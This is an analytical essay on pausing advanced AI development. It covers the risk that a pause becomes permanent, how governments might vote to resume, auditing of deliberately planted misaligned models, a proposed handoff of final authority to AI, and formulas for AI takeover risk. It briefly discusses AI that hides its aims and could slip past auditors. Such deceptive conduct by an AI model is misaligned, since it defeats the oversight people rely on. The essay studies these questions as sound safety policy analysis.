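In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI by law, with no fixed end date, and delay its spread by more than ten years. His main example of how this could happen unintentionally is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The moratorium became part of a permanent phase-out. New nuclear plants stayed legal in the United States, but increasingly strict rules helped keep capacity flat from 1990.

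These precedents are weaker than they appear. Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the moratorium revived a policy that had wide support. Barnett also lists the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium as one that later became permanent, but it broke down in 1961, two years before the test ban treaty. He acknowledges that other pauses, including those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, ended quickly.

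His argument about evidence is more persuasive. Because people mainly fear an AI that hides its aims, he doubts that anyone could prove a new system safe within decades. If nobody can meet PauseAI's condition for resuming, the pause becomes a permanent ban in practice, even though PauseAI sees that clear condition as protection against one. Overhang makes this worse because it makes a pause more frightening to end as time passes. People who depended on the pause, such as workers whose jobs AI would replace, might also oppose ending it, however good the safety evidence was.

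A fixed end date would avoid this, but the pause might then end before anyone was ready. Governments could instead require a vote every two years to extend it, with a published account of what safety researchers had learned. Training would resume unless the vote passed, which suits people who think delay would do great harm. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would want the pause to continue until governments voted to end it.

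### Who would decide to resume, and on what evidence

Plan A has governments raise the permitted level of capability together, at the same rate, but it leaves open how they would settle disagreements. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

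The critic of the plan replies that countries sign agreements to avoid settling things this way, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. One of the plan's authors answers that any better procedure would be welcome and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. It may be an improvement while both countries are raising the limit, but after a complete stop either could prolong the pause by refusing to discuss it.

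The voting rule would affect whether a pause ended too early or too late. In this illustration, governments judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of approving a safe restart and a 20% chance of approving an unsafe one.

| Governments that must agree | Chance of approving a safe restart | Chance of approving an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 20% |
| Two | 49% | 4% |
| Five | 17% | 0.03% |

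Requiring five governments to agree almost rules out a reckless restart but makes an endless pause more likely. Repeated votes raise the risk of an unsafe restart. If two governments voted every year, there would be a 34% chance that they would approve one at least once in ten years. They should therefore vote again only when there is new evidence. In practice, governments that rely on the same experts would often make the same mistake.

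A standard short of proof is possible. Researchers could deliberately build misaligned models under tight security, as Plan A recommends, and see whether independent auditors catch them. If auditors missed one such model in ten, they would have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, so catching all 30 would be good evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, so the record of solved problems that MIRI suggests would still matter.

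The restart could begin with a single training run at a monitored site. PauseAI wants a way to approve particular runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems. If the new model passed its audits over several months, both governments could raise the limit by one step and repeat the process. If it failed, they would return to the previous limit, which would be possible only if nobody had released the model's weights.

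Plan A ends with a handoff around 2040. Once people are very confident in the AI systems, the systems get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander argues that this would remove the danger of human leaders breaking the deal. But much of the remaining risk would then depend on whether people are right that the systems are aligned. He adds that if the systems then said they needed until 2100 to build superintelligence safely, people should let them wait. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handoff, and thezvi says the authors would too.

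### How likely a pause must be to hold

A simple calculation combines several of these objections. Let N be the risk of takeover without a pause, H the risk if a pause holds and F the risk if it fails. A pause lowers the expected risk if its chance of holding is greater than (F − N)/(F − H). With illustrative values of N = 30%, H = 15% and F = 36%, this threshold is 6/21, or about 29%.

| Assumptions | Chance of holding that a pause needs |
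|---|---|
| N = 30%, H = 15%, F = 36% | 29% |
| A pause that holds lowers the risk only to 20% | 38% |
| Other dangers of the pause add 3 percentage points, whether it holds or fails | 43% |
| A failed pause leaves a risk of 45% | 50% |
| A failed pause leaves a risk of 27% | Any chance is enough |
| Very high risk anyway: N = 90%, H = 45%, F = 95% | 10% |
| Low risk unless a pause fails: N = 10%, H = 5%, F = 36% | 84% |

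The last two rows correspond to a point in Davidson's essay. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain has little to lose from a failed pause, but someone who expects a chip shortage to prevent a fast takeoff could make things much worse by supporting a plan that creates the missing chips.

The same calculation can include the chance that a pause never ends. If that chance is 10%, and an endless pause would be half as bad as a takeover, the pause needs about a 35% chance of holding and then ending properly, instead of 29%.

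The value of F depends on how much faster takeoff would be after a collapse. In the earlier illustration, each tenfold increase in safety work removed 30% of the remaining risk. A takeoff about three times as fast leaves a third of the time for that work, which raises a 30% risk to about 36%. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold increase in computing power would make takeoff that much faster. A hundredfold increase would raise the risk to 43%, and the pause would need a 46% chance of holding. With Davidson's figure for 2040, the risk would be 81% and the pause would need a 77% chance of holding.

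All of this assumes that nothing learned during the pause was useful afterwards. If even a tenth of the safety work from a two-year pause carried over, the same formula would put the risk after a collapse at about 21%, and a failed pause would be better than none. The formula probably understates the risk of a failed pause, because it counts only the amount of safety work and ignores how little time governments would have to react. But it shows why the objection is strongest when a pause collapses early or its research proves useless on more capable systems.

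In the earlier example of presidents withdrawing, an agreement had a 51% chance of surviving three elections. That chance would be enough for a pause that kept the number of chips roughly constant, but not for one that let the number grow 10,000-fold, unless the threat to destroy the chips worked.
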